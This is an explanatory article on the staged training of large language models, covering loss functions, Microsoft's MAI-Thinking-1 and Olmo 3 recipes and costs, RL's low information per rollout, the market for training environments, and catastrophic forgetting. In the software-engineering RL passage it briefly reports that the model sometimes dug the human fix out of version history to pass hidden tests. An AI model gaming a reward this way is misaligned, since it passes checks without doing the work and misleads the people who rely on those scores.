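# Replacing the staged training of large language models: the reasons and the proposed alternatives

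## How a language model is trained today

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Repeatedly picking one piece, appending it and running the program again produces a sentence, and eventually an essay or working software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

Developers train large language models in a fixed sequence of stages, each with its own data and often its own learning method. This staged training has four main stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Mid-training continues that work on a smaller, selected body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with answers written or chosen in advance. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its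 own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. SFT and RL make up most of post-training, which is everything developers do after mid-training to make a model useful and safe.

Some researchers consider this sequence expensive and argue that its stages undermine one another's results. They want to merge or replace the stages. The stages have a good deal in common mathematically, which affects how big a change this would be.

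### Weights, tokens and the next-token loss

A language model consists of a fixed series of calculations and the numbers used in them, called weights. Large models today have billions to trillions of weights. These start out random, and training adjusts them. A copy of the weights saved during training is called a checkpoint. To begin each later stage, developers load the last checkpoint from the previous stage and continue training on different data.

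Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, the vocabulary has 200,019 of them. At every position in a text the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The measure of error, or loss, for a text of T tokens is

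Loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, given all the tokens before it, averaged over the text. A correct token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. The training program then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss (the full set of these slopes is the gradient) and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Microsoft's program processed 134 million tokens before each step, so 30 trillion tokens of pre-training took about 220,000 steps.

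### What each stage takes in and hands on

Pre-training uses raw text from the web, books, code and scientific papers. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says that this stage typically uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and that laboratories gather 10 to 20 times more than they use. The text needs no labels because the next token serves as the right answer at each position. Pre-training produces a base model, which has wide knowledge and fluent language but mostly continues whatever text it receives. In Lambert's example, the prompt was "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B output George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

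Mid-training uses the same loss as pre-training, but developers change the data mixture (the proportions of text from different sources) and usually lower the learning rate towards the end. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the typical ingredients: mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, long documents, and some general text to protect the abilities the model already has. Meta's Llama 3 team, for instance, gave new datasets a weight of 30% and kept its ordinary pre-training blend for the other 70%. The general text distinguishes mid-training from continued pre-training, in which someone adapts a finished model to a field such as law or medicine and accepts that it may lose general ability. Mid-training is much harder to distinguish from pre-training, because the optimiser, the part of the program that changes the weights, keeps working in the same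 way on better text.

SFT keeps the loss too, with one alteration. Each example now has a prompt x and an answer y, and only the tokens of the answer count:

Loss = −(1/|y|) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model still reads the prompt, because the probabilities for the answer depend on it, but is not trained to predict it. Without this masking, nine tenths of the training signal from an example with a 900-token prompt and a 100-token answer would train the model to imitate the user. Special marker tokens show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, stresses that the practical settings differ more between pre-training and SFT than the formula does. For the open model OLMo 2, the learning rate peaked at 0.0003 in pre-training and at 0.00001 in SFT, thirty times lower, and the SFT batches were far smaller. People fix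 the data for both stages before training starts, and nothing the model does during training changes it.

Reinforcement learning breaks with that. Here developers supply prompts and a way of scoring, and the model supplies the answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the process as a game in which every token is a move. The position on the board is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the score usually arrives only after the last token. One complete answer, or one complete course of action where the model uses tools along the way, is a rollout. The score may come from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer, or from another language model acting as a judge. It may also be a verifiable reward, one that a program can compute, such as whether the final answer to an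 equation is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Whatever its origin, the aim is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

J = E[R(x, y)], where x comes from the set of prompts and y from the model itself

This poses a difficulty that the next-token loss does not have. A test suite returns a pass or a fail, and there is no way to calculate how a small change in a weight would alter the verdict. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, goes through the standard way around this. For a single prompt, J is a sum over all possible answers, each answer's probability p(y | x) times its reward. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the weights. Only its probability does, so the gradient of J is the sum of R(x, y) · ∇p(y | x). By the chain rule ∇p equals p · ∇log p. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over answers that the model generates:

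∇J = E[R(x, y) · ∇log p(y | x)]

This is the policy gradient. The term log p(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the same quantity that SFT increases. SFT gives every example answer equal weight, while RL replaces the examples with the model's own answers and weights each one according to its reward. Some proposals for a single training objective start from this similarity. Learning from the current model's own outputs is called on-policy learning, and it is the main difference between RL and the earlier stages.

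In practice, developers subtract an average from the rewards, which makes the gradient much less noisy without changing its expected direction. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The training step then makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight were wrong, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. RL in this form therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is one good reason to do it after pre-training. Many developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from the checkpoint it started with, though Lambert notes that this penalty has become less common in training for reasoning.

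### One attempt or many: pass@1 and pass@k

Debates about what RL does to a model often use two measures of success. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem is right. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89%.

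Pass@1 and pass@10 can rank two models differently over a set of problems. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 10%, so its pass@1 is 30%. Model B solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so its pass@1 is 45%. With ten attempts per problem, A's pass@10 is 83% and B's is 50%. B is better for a user who wants one answer, but A can solve more kinds of problem if someone can pick out the correct attempts.

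### How the sequence arose

The sequence developed gradually. After the first large pre-trained models of 2018, such as OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT, developers usually pre-trained a model once and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that one model could handle many tasks if the prompt contained a few examples, and several groups then began to fine-tune a single model on large collections of instructions.

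OpenAI's InstructGPT, in March 2022, set the pattern for the chatbots that followed. Lambert's *Training Overview* lists its three steps: SFT on about 10,000 examples, training a reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and RL against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. These numbers are now outdated. Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then finished with a short run of RL on verifiable rewards, using about 10,000 prompts. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made RL on verifiable rewards the main part of training its R1 model. DeepSeek ran RL on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving, used the resulting model to generate most of a new SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of RL.

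The names for the training stages came into use after the stages themselves. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the word "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public with GPT-4 in 2023. "Mid-training" came into use with no agreed meaning. Tu and colleagues found that the developers of Microsoft's phi-3.5 used it for a phase that added more languages and longer documents, Yi-Lightning's developers for a period of controlled shifts in the data, and OLMo 2's developers for a falling learning rate combined with a new data mixture.

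The recipes changed again in 2026. Many developers now train several specialist models from one starting point and then merge them by distillation, which trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' outputs or token probabilities. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. RL has also grown from a minor final step into the largest use of computing power at the leading laboratories, according to one estimate he cites.

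### MAI-Thinking-1, stage by stage

The developers of the most complex models have not published full recipes. Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 is unusually detailed, and that makes it worth following closely even though the model was not the strongest of its day. (In Microsoft's own tests, human raters preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 52% of comparisons and MAI-Thinking-1 in 43%.)

Its base model has about a trillion weights. Half of its layers contain 512 interchangeable blocks, or "experts", and send each token through only eight of them, so processing a token uses about 35 billion weights. Pre-training ran on 8,192 Nvidia chips and used 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code.

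| Source | Share of pre-training tokens | Average times the model saw each token |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| General web text | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.06 |

The last column shows where good text is scarce. The model went through the mathematics text more than five times, while nearly half of the web text went unused. The team excluded text generated by language models and tried to filter it out of the web pages. To choose the proportions, it trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and compared their next-token loss on private test documents, with coding counting for half of the total. The team would have preferred to put every candidate through post-training and compare the finished models, but that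 would have cost too much.

Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens from the same corpus, filtered more strictly. Code stayed at about 55% of the data, while science and mathematics rose from 21% to 35% and everything else fell from 24% to 10%. Mid-training also lengthened the training sequences from 16,384 tokens to 65,536, and then to 262,144 for the final 150 billion tokens. Choices made in one stage can affect the results of a later one. Developers commonly lower the learning rate during pre-training to a hundredth of its peak, but Microsoft stopped at a tenth because the model then performed better after RL.

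Microsoft went straight to RL without the SFT stage that usually comes first, starting from a checkpoint that had never been trained on examples of written-out reasoning. The prompt included a plain instruction to think first and then answer, and the model developed its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, during RL. The team trained three specialist models separately: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

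The science specialist had the longest run. Its data came to more than five million problems with checkable answers, which the team extracted from textbooks, papers, forums and competitions, along with 160,000 programming problems. For each problem the model wrote 16 trial answers. If between 5% and 80% of these were right, it wrote a full set of 128, and the problem entered training only if the success rate of that set lay between 10% and 80%. This is the eight-answer example on an industrial scale, since problems that are always or never solved give no signal. The reward had three parts:

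R = R(task) + 0.5 · R(language) − 0.25 · R(length)

The language term penalised each non-English word in the chain of thought, because such words tended to appear before training became unstable. The length term penalised long answers, especially on problems the model usually got right, so the model could still reason at length where needed. Microsoft first capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, then raised the cap in steps to 128,000, at which point it dropped the length penalty.

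For software engineering, the team began with 102 million proposed code changes on the website GitHub and ended with 265,617 working exercises. Each contains a real codebase, a description of a fault, and tests that the model cannot see. The model gets the reward only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. It sometimes searched the project's version history for the human programmers' fix, so the team had to remove those records. The third specialist needed less clear-cut scores, which came from AI judges with written criteria, rule-based checks, and a reward model built on the same base model and trained on human ratings. For safety prompts, an answer that broke the safety policy got the minimum reward, however good it was otherwise.

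When one of these RL runs collapsed, or when a better base model became available, the team collected about a million successful rollouts, used them for SFT on a mid-trained checkpoint, and resumed RL from there. It also merged the specialists through SFT on their collected answers. Science and coding supplied 56% of those examples but 89% of the tokens, because chains of thought on hard problems are so long. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, and agentic work supplied the remaining 11% of the examples. A final, light round of RL improved safety and style. The team kept some science and coding problems in this round because it had seen reasoning performance slowly decline without them.

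The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. Both scores are pass@1 estimates averaged over four runs. The model went through pre-training, mid-training, RL with interludes of SFT, SFT again, and RL again. The familiar list of four stages therefore describes the kinds of training used better than their order.

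### Why developers keep the stages apart

The available data partly explains the order of the stages. Trillions of tokens of raw text exist, and a model can train on them without an answer key. Problems that can be scored reliably are scarce and take a lot of work to make. Microsoft's team found 4.87 million code changes that looked suitable, but only about 5% passed all the checks. It makes sense to learn as much as possible from raw text first, particularly since RL cannot start from a model that always fails.

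RL also uses the hardware differently. In pre-training, all the chips read text and update weights, whereas most of the work in RL is generating answers. Microsoft's largest RL job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated rollouts and 768 did the learning. YOLO, Microsoft's training program from the earlier stages, still handled the updates, but the team had to build a second system, Rocket, to coordinate the job and use a third, SGLang, to generate text. The team also had to copy updated weights from the learning chips to the generating chips at regular intervals. The two groups of chips computed slightly different probabilities for the same token, and over long answers those differences could ruin a run. A developer who mixed RL into pre-training would have to run this whole setup from the start.

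Reuse is probably the strongest commercial argument for training in stages, because a model pre-trained once can serve many purposes. Microsoft used one base model to make three specialists and the reward model that graded one of them. Developers in the open community have applied the Tülu 3 recipe to base models from several organisations. A company that finds a fault in post-training can go back to the pre-trained checkpoint and try again without repeating months of work. Training separate specialists also lets groups of engineers work in parallel.

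In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2025) believes that many leading models come from semi-isolated teams, with one designing the network, another cleaning the pre-training data, another building the infrastructure and another doing the post-training. He thinks this division is convenient but probably holds progress back, because some of the best questions involve more than one team. One example is how to filter pre-training text to suit the behaviour that post-training is later meant to bring out.

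## What the stages cost

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its language models along with the finished weights. It also accounts for the time and hardware that went into them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that their reasoning model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Charging each stage for the whole cluster for as long as the stage lasted gives this breakdown:

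| Stage | What the team ran | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens, on 512 chips for 9.5 days and 1,024 chips for 35 | 44.5 | $2.19 million |
| Mid-training | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, later merged | 1.5 | $74,000 |
| Long-document training | 100 billion tokens | 1 | $49,000 |
| SFT | Four learning rates side by side, on 256 chips each | 2 | $98,000 |
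| Direct preference optimisation | Trials of several learning rates, on 64 chips each | about 2 | $98,000 |
| RL | Final runs, with at least a day lost to stability problems | 5 | $246,000 |

(Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Its two days are what remains of the nine that post-training took in all.)

This method slightly overstates pre-training, because half the cluster was not used for it during the first nine and a half days. Counting only the chips in use, pre-training took about 977,000 chip-hours, or $1.95 million. Pre-training was by far the largest item under either method.

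Post-training was still expensive for the amount of data it used. It took 16% of the money, yet *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of what a single base model is trained on. Much of the difference arises because the team pre-trained the model once but ran each post-training stage several times, since nobody can yet work out the best settings for RL in advance. The team also had to test checkpoints between stages, and those tests are slow with a model that generates thousands of tokens per answer. About 12 of the 48 hours of SFT went on testing, merging and choosing a checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the usual figure for pre-training hours leaves all of this out. It also leaves out the work of restoring any ability that a later stage damages.

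After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training added about $226,000 and brought post-training to 22% of the total cost.

Pre-training can take an even larger share of the chip-hours in a cheaper project. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 chip-hours and €500,000 for an open model, with about 235,000 hours for pre-training, 12,000 for mid-training, 2,000 for long documents and 4,000 for post-training. The chips ran at 21% of their peak speed during pre-training and 8% during mid-training, so they did much less computation per hour in mid-training.

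### Final runs and experiments

The Olmo 3 bill excludes the earlier research. The team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it quickly to the large one. At commercial developers, such research costs several times more than the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

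Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, over slightly different twelve-month periods. Denain and Wu put the final training runs at 22.6% of the total for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. They had to estimate the cost of those runs from the number of calculations, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them, so the margins of error are wide. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12%.

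Spending can also be divided by type of training. The estimate of RL's growth that Lambert cites, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, does this for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pre-training took 67% of their computing in the first quarter of 2024 and is projected to take 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL is projected to rise from 5% to 55%. These figures are compatible with Denain and Wu's, since an abandoned RL experiment presumably counts as RL in the SemiAnalysis breakdown.

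Spending on pre-training can grow even as its share of the total falls. Anthropic's spending on computing has been roughly quadrupling each year and OpenAI's roughly tripling, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At those rates, if pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7% over eleven quarters, spending on it would still grow to roughly two to five times its starting level.

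Not every developer has moved this far towards RL. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, believe that post-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much computing as its pre-training. They put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5% in January 2026.

Final training runs for frontier models may cost less than the industry's budgets suggest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes RL, though someone replied there that the largest models may exceed that figure. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips and prices, 10²⁶ calculations would cost around $200 million at the efficiency of pre-training, and several times that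 at the efficiency of RL. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although this included the cost of serving customers. So a replacement for staged training would save a leading developer fairly little unless it reduced the number of experiments as well as the cost of the final run.

### How much a rollout can teach

RL is expensive partly because each attempt gives the model so little to learn from. Information theory makes this precise. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so rare events carry more than common ones and the result of a fair coin toss carries exactly one bit. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a right-or-wrong reward carries on average

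H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. When the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the success provides 6.6 bits but each of the 99 failures provides only 0.014, so the average is about 0.08. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99 times in a hundred also gets about 0.08 bits per attempt, which is a problem for developers who want to make a good model highly reliable. Microsoft's rule of training only on problems with a success rate between 10% and 80% kept the average above 0.47 bits.

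The formula does not include the length of the attempt, so a pass after 100,000 tokens of reasoning carries no more information than a pass after ten.

Next-token prediction gives feedback at every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord concludes that moving from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning (RL) cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

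Ord's estimate for pre-training starts from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Picking out one token takes about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. A partly trained model can also use the context, which leaves about 3 bits per token for most of the run. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion weights, able to store some 30 trillion bits, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

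For RL, he assumes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, or less than 0.0001 bits per token, because DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in its second. For long software tasks, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, because the testing organisation METR let OpenAI's reasoning model o3 use about 16 million tokens, input included, on each task. Dividing 3 bits by these rates gives factors of 30,000 and 3 million. The bottom of his published range corresponds to attempts of about 300 tokens, so the range is, if anything, conservative for the long tasks that developers now care about most.

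Rollouts can also take a long time. Lambert reports Microsoft's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median time was 7 minutes for mathematics and science, 34 minutes for competitive programming and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. A pass-or-fail test yields at most one bit of information from those 93 minutes. Rollouts run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing. Lambert also lists requirements that small experiments tend to miss, such as memory for long contexts and language models to grade answers that no program can check.

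### What the few bits are worth

Ord says his figures are upper limits. A model may fail to learn much of the information available in pre-training, and much of that information is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether a program works is nearly always useful.

Figures from late 2026 suggest that the bits from RL add a great deal to a model's capability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, later training is the likely reason. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on an index of capability. He attributes much of the gain to RL.

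Extra pre-training helped less in this case. OpenAI scaled up GPT-4.5's pre-training about tenfold from GPT-4, and its pre-training loss was better than o3's. Yet it scored 137, 12 points below o3, according to Radar Digital's report of Kaplan's data. In the same data, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The test conditions varied between models, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

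Ord thinks the real drawback of RL will be a loss of breadth, and these scores do not settle whether he is right. Pre-training covers everything people have written about, and early GPT models had abilities their developers had not expected. RL improves the skills a model practises. Ord recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects RL to keep producing impressive results on the tasks developers choose, with fewer gains elsewhere. A capability index of the usual tests is a poor check on this, because developers train for the same kinds of task.

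Developers can also get more feedback from each attempt. A score for partial success carries more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. On-policy distillation provides more feedback by having a stronger teacher model supply its own probabilities at every token of the model's answer, so 10,000 tokens bring 10,000 pieces of feedback. Lambert lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models trained this way. The method only partly answers Ord, because it takes little compute to pass on what the teachers learned, but these recipes first train the teachers with ordinary RL, which takes as much compute as before.

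Ord's claim that there had been little progress in scaling up pre-training since GPT-4 is now out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster. Ord's arithmetic about RL still holds, but developers have not had to rely on RL alone.

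### The trade in practice tasks

RL also requires problems that can be scored reliably, and their scarcity has created a market for them. Each problem comes in an environment, which consists of the software the model works in and a way to score the result. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

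Some of these companies hire programmers to copy websites such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering a meal without using the real site. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Other companies imitate office software such as Slack or Salesforce, and combine several programs into one longer task. For instance, the model might get a message during a coding job asking for a change.

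Coding environments are in greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their private code. Much of the work of turning code into tasks is now automated. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that began with 450,000 proposed code changes. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each candidate, and a program then checked that at least one test failed before the human fix and that every test passed after it. Just under 5% remained, or 21,336 tasks, close to Microsoft's yield from its own collection. Another project, SWE-smith, makes new tasks by adding bugs to working code.

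Training in fields without such tests requires doctors, lawyers and financial specialists to design tasks, write reference solutions and draw up marking schemes, usually on contracts of at least three months. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, one of the firms that recruit these specialists, has revenue close to $1 billion a year. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, probably to keep prices down. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more, and it is building its own team to replace some of them.

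Prices at the top of the market have kept rising. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a July 2026 report on a SemiAnalysis discussion, Xu Chao puts the laboratories' data budgets for the year at more than $10 billion and the price of a good software-engineering task at more than $10,000. Nobody pays that much for every task; at $10,000 each, Microsoft's 265,617 coding exercises would have cost over $2.6 billion.

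### Is so much rehearsal a bad sign?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees this trade as evidence that the models are poor learners. People learn the programs they need on the job instead of rehearsing every one beforehand. If models will soon be able to do the same, he argues, paying to train them on Excel and web browsers is pointless. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence, which he defines roughly as AI that can automate 95% of knowledge work, is not close. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who calls the effort "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", when companies paid to have specialists' reasoning written into software by hand.

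One of two replies Patel considers is that developers need RL only to build an automated AI researcher, which could then discover a better way to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that a company with this plan would have no reason to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. This last point seems weak to me as stated, because a company that sells office software assistants today has an obvious reason to teach them that, whatever it expects of its models in two years.

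The other reply is about cost, and Patel accepts part of it. A developer teaches a skill once, and every copy of the model then has it. Three hundred website copies at $20,000 each cost $6 million, or six cents per person for a product with 100 million users. The developer can also reuse the website copies to train the next model. Kourabi and Patel report that records of earlier attempts go back into mid-training. A model that could learn to use a browser on the job would still waste effort if it had to learn separately for each customer.

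RL training is also becoming more efficient. Improvements to the Olmo team's software made its RL training four times faster. Most of the work in RL is generating text, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supports about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. Longer tasks can easily use up that gain, since an attempt that runs ten times as long takes at least ten times as much computation and still produces only one score.

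Sharing the cost works well for browsers and spreadsheets, but much less well for skills that only one employer needs. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a standard problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and has other small tasks, each of which would need its own training run. Cheaper training helps here only if collecting the examples and training the model cost less than showing a new employee what to look for.

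## How the stages interfere with one another

Besides costing a lot, staged training may give a worse model than the same data and computing power could. Developers usually tune one stage at a time. They compare several pre-trained models, keep the one with the best score, and only then try out settings for post-training. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write this as two searches, one after the other:

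Best base model = the M with the highest Score_pre(M)

Best final model = the P with the highest Score_post(P applied to the best base model)

A developer can instead search over M and P together for the highest Score_post. This can never give a worse result, because the joint search includes the pair found by the separate searches. But it requires far more training. With ten candidate settings for each of three stages, tuning them in turn takes 30 runs, while trying every combination means training 1,000 sequences. How much a developer loses by tuning in turn depends on how strongly one stage affects the next.

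### Forgetting earlier abilities

A model that trains on something new tends to get worse at what it could do before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because a language model's abilities share the same weights, and the gradient reflects only the current training data. If an SFT dataset contains only Python code, the loss does not change when a training step damages the model's French. During pre-training, a later batch would contain some French and repair the damage, but this SFT dataset has no French to do so.

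Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate the damage with a standard approximation. If θ stands for the weights of the base model, Δ for the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L for the pre-training loss, then

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · Δ + ½ · ΔᵀHΔ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes in each direction. After long pre-training the slope itself, ∇L, is close to zero, so the middle term nearly disappears and leaves

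Forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights have moved and κ is the curvature, or sharpness, of the loss in that direction. Doubling the distance quadruples the predicted forgetting, and for the same distance, the model forgets more where the loss curves more sharply. When Watts and colleagues checked the formula against real fine-tuning runs, it usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

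One way to reduce forgetting is to take smaller steps. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four open models of about a billion weights each on a set of Anthropic's dialogue data, using a range of learning rates, and followed their scores on six tests of general ability. SFT always lowered those scores. When two runs had reached the same SFT loss, the run with the higher learning rate had forgotten more. The reason seems to be that a step twice as large changes the model's internal activity about twice as much, but improves the loss by less than twice as much. Large steps therefore disturb more of the model for the same amount of learning. (Rofin and colleagues matched the runs by their loss on the training examples, so the result doesn't say which learning rate gives the best answers to new instructions.)

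The other way is to start fine-tuning from a flatter region, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Watts and colleagues pre-trained models with an existing method that favours such regions, called sharpness-aware minimisation. Each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by 0.5 after ordinary pre-training but by only 0.1 after sharpness-aware pre-training, when both versions learned code equally well.

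The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, so the team also tried using it only at the end of training. They mid-trained the open model OLMo 2 1B on 50 billion tokens, once with each method. Before SFT, the sharpness-aware version scored slightly worse on a set of standard tests, at 42.9 against 43.2. But it forgot 31% less when fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. It brought no improvement on a music dataset, and the team did not test RL.

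Developers can also keep some of the old data in the later stages, as Microsoft did in its last round of RL. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this mixing to all of training and reports that it helps preserve broader abilities.

### Pre-training for too long

If curvature determines how much a model forgets, anything in pre-training that raises curvature will harm the later stages. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that long pre-training can harm them. The researchers took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 1B and fine-tuned each one on the same instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the last checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the one at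 2.3 trillion tokens on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. This put it level with the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

To find the cause, they trained much smaller models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, but eventually the sensitivity won. The team could prove that this happens in a simplified network of two linear layers, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning the n-th feature, of strength σₙ, changes the loss after noise by at least

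(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. While features are strong this limit is negative and the loss can still fall. Once σₙ drops below 2dγ², learning another feature has to make the noisy network worse.

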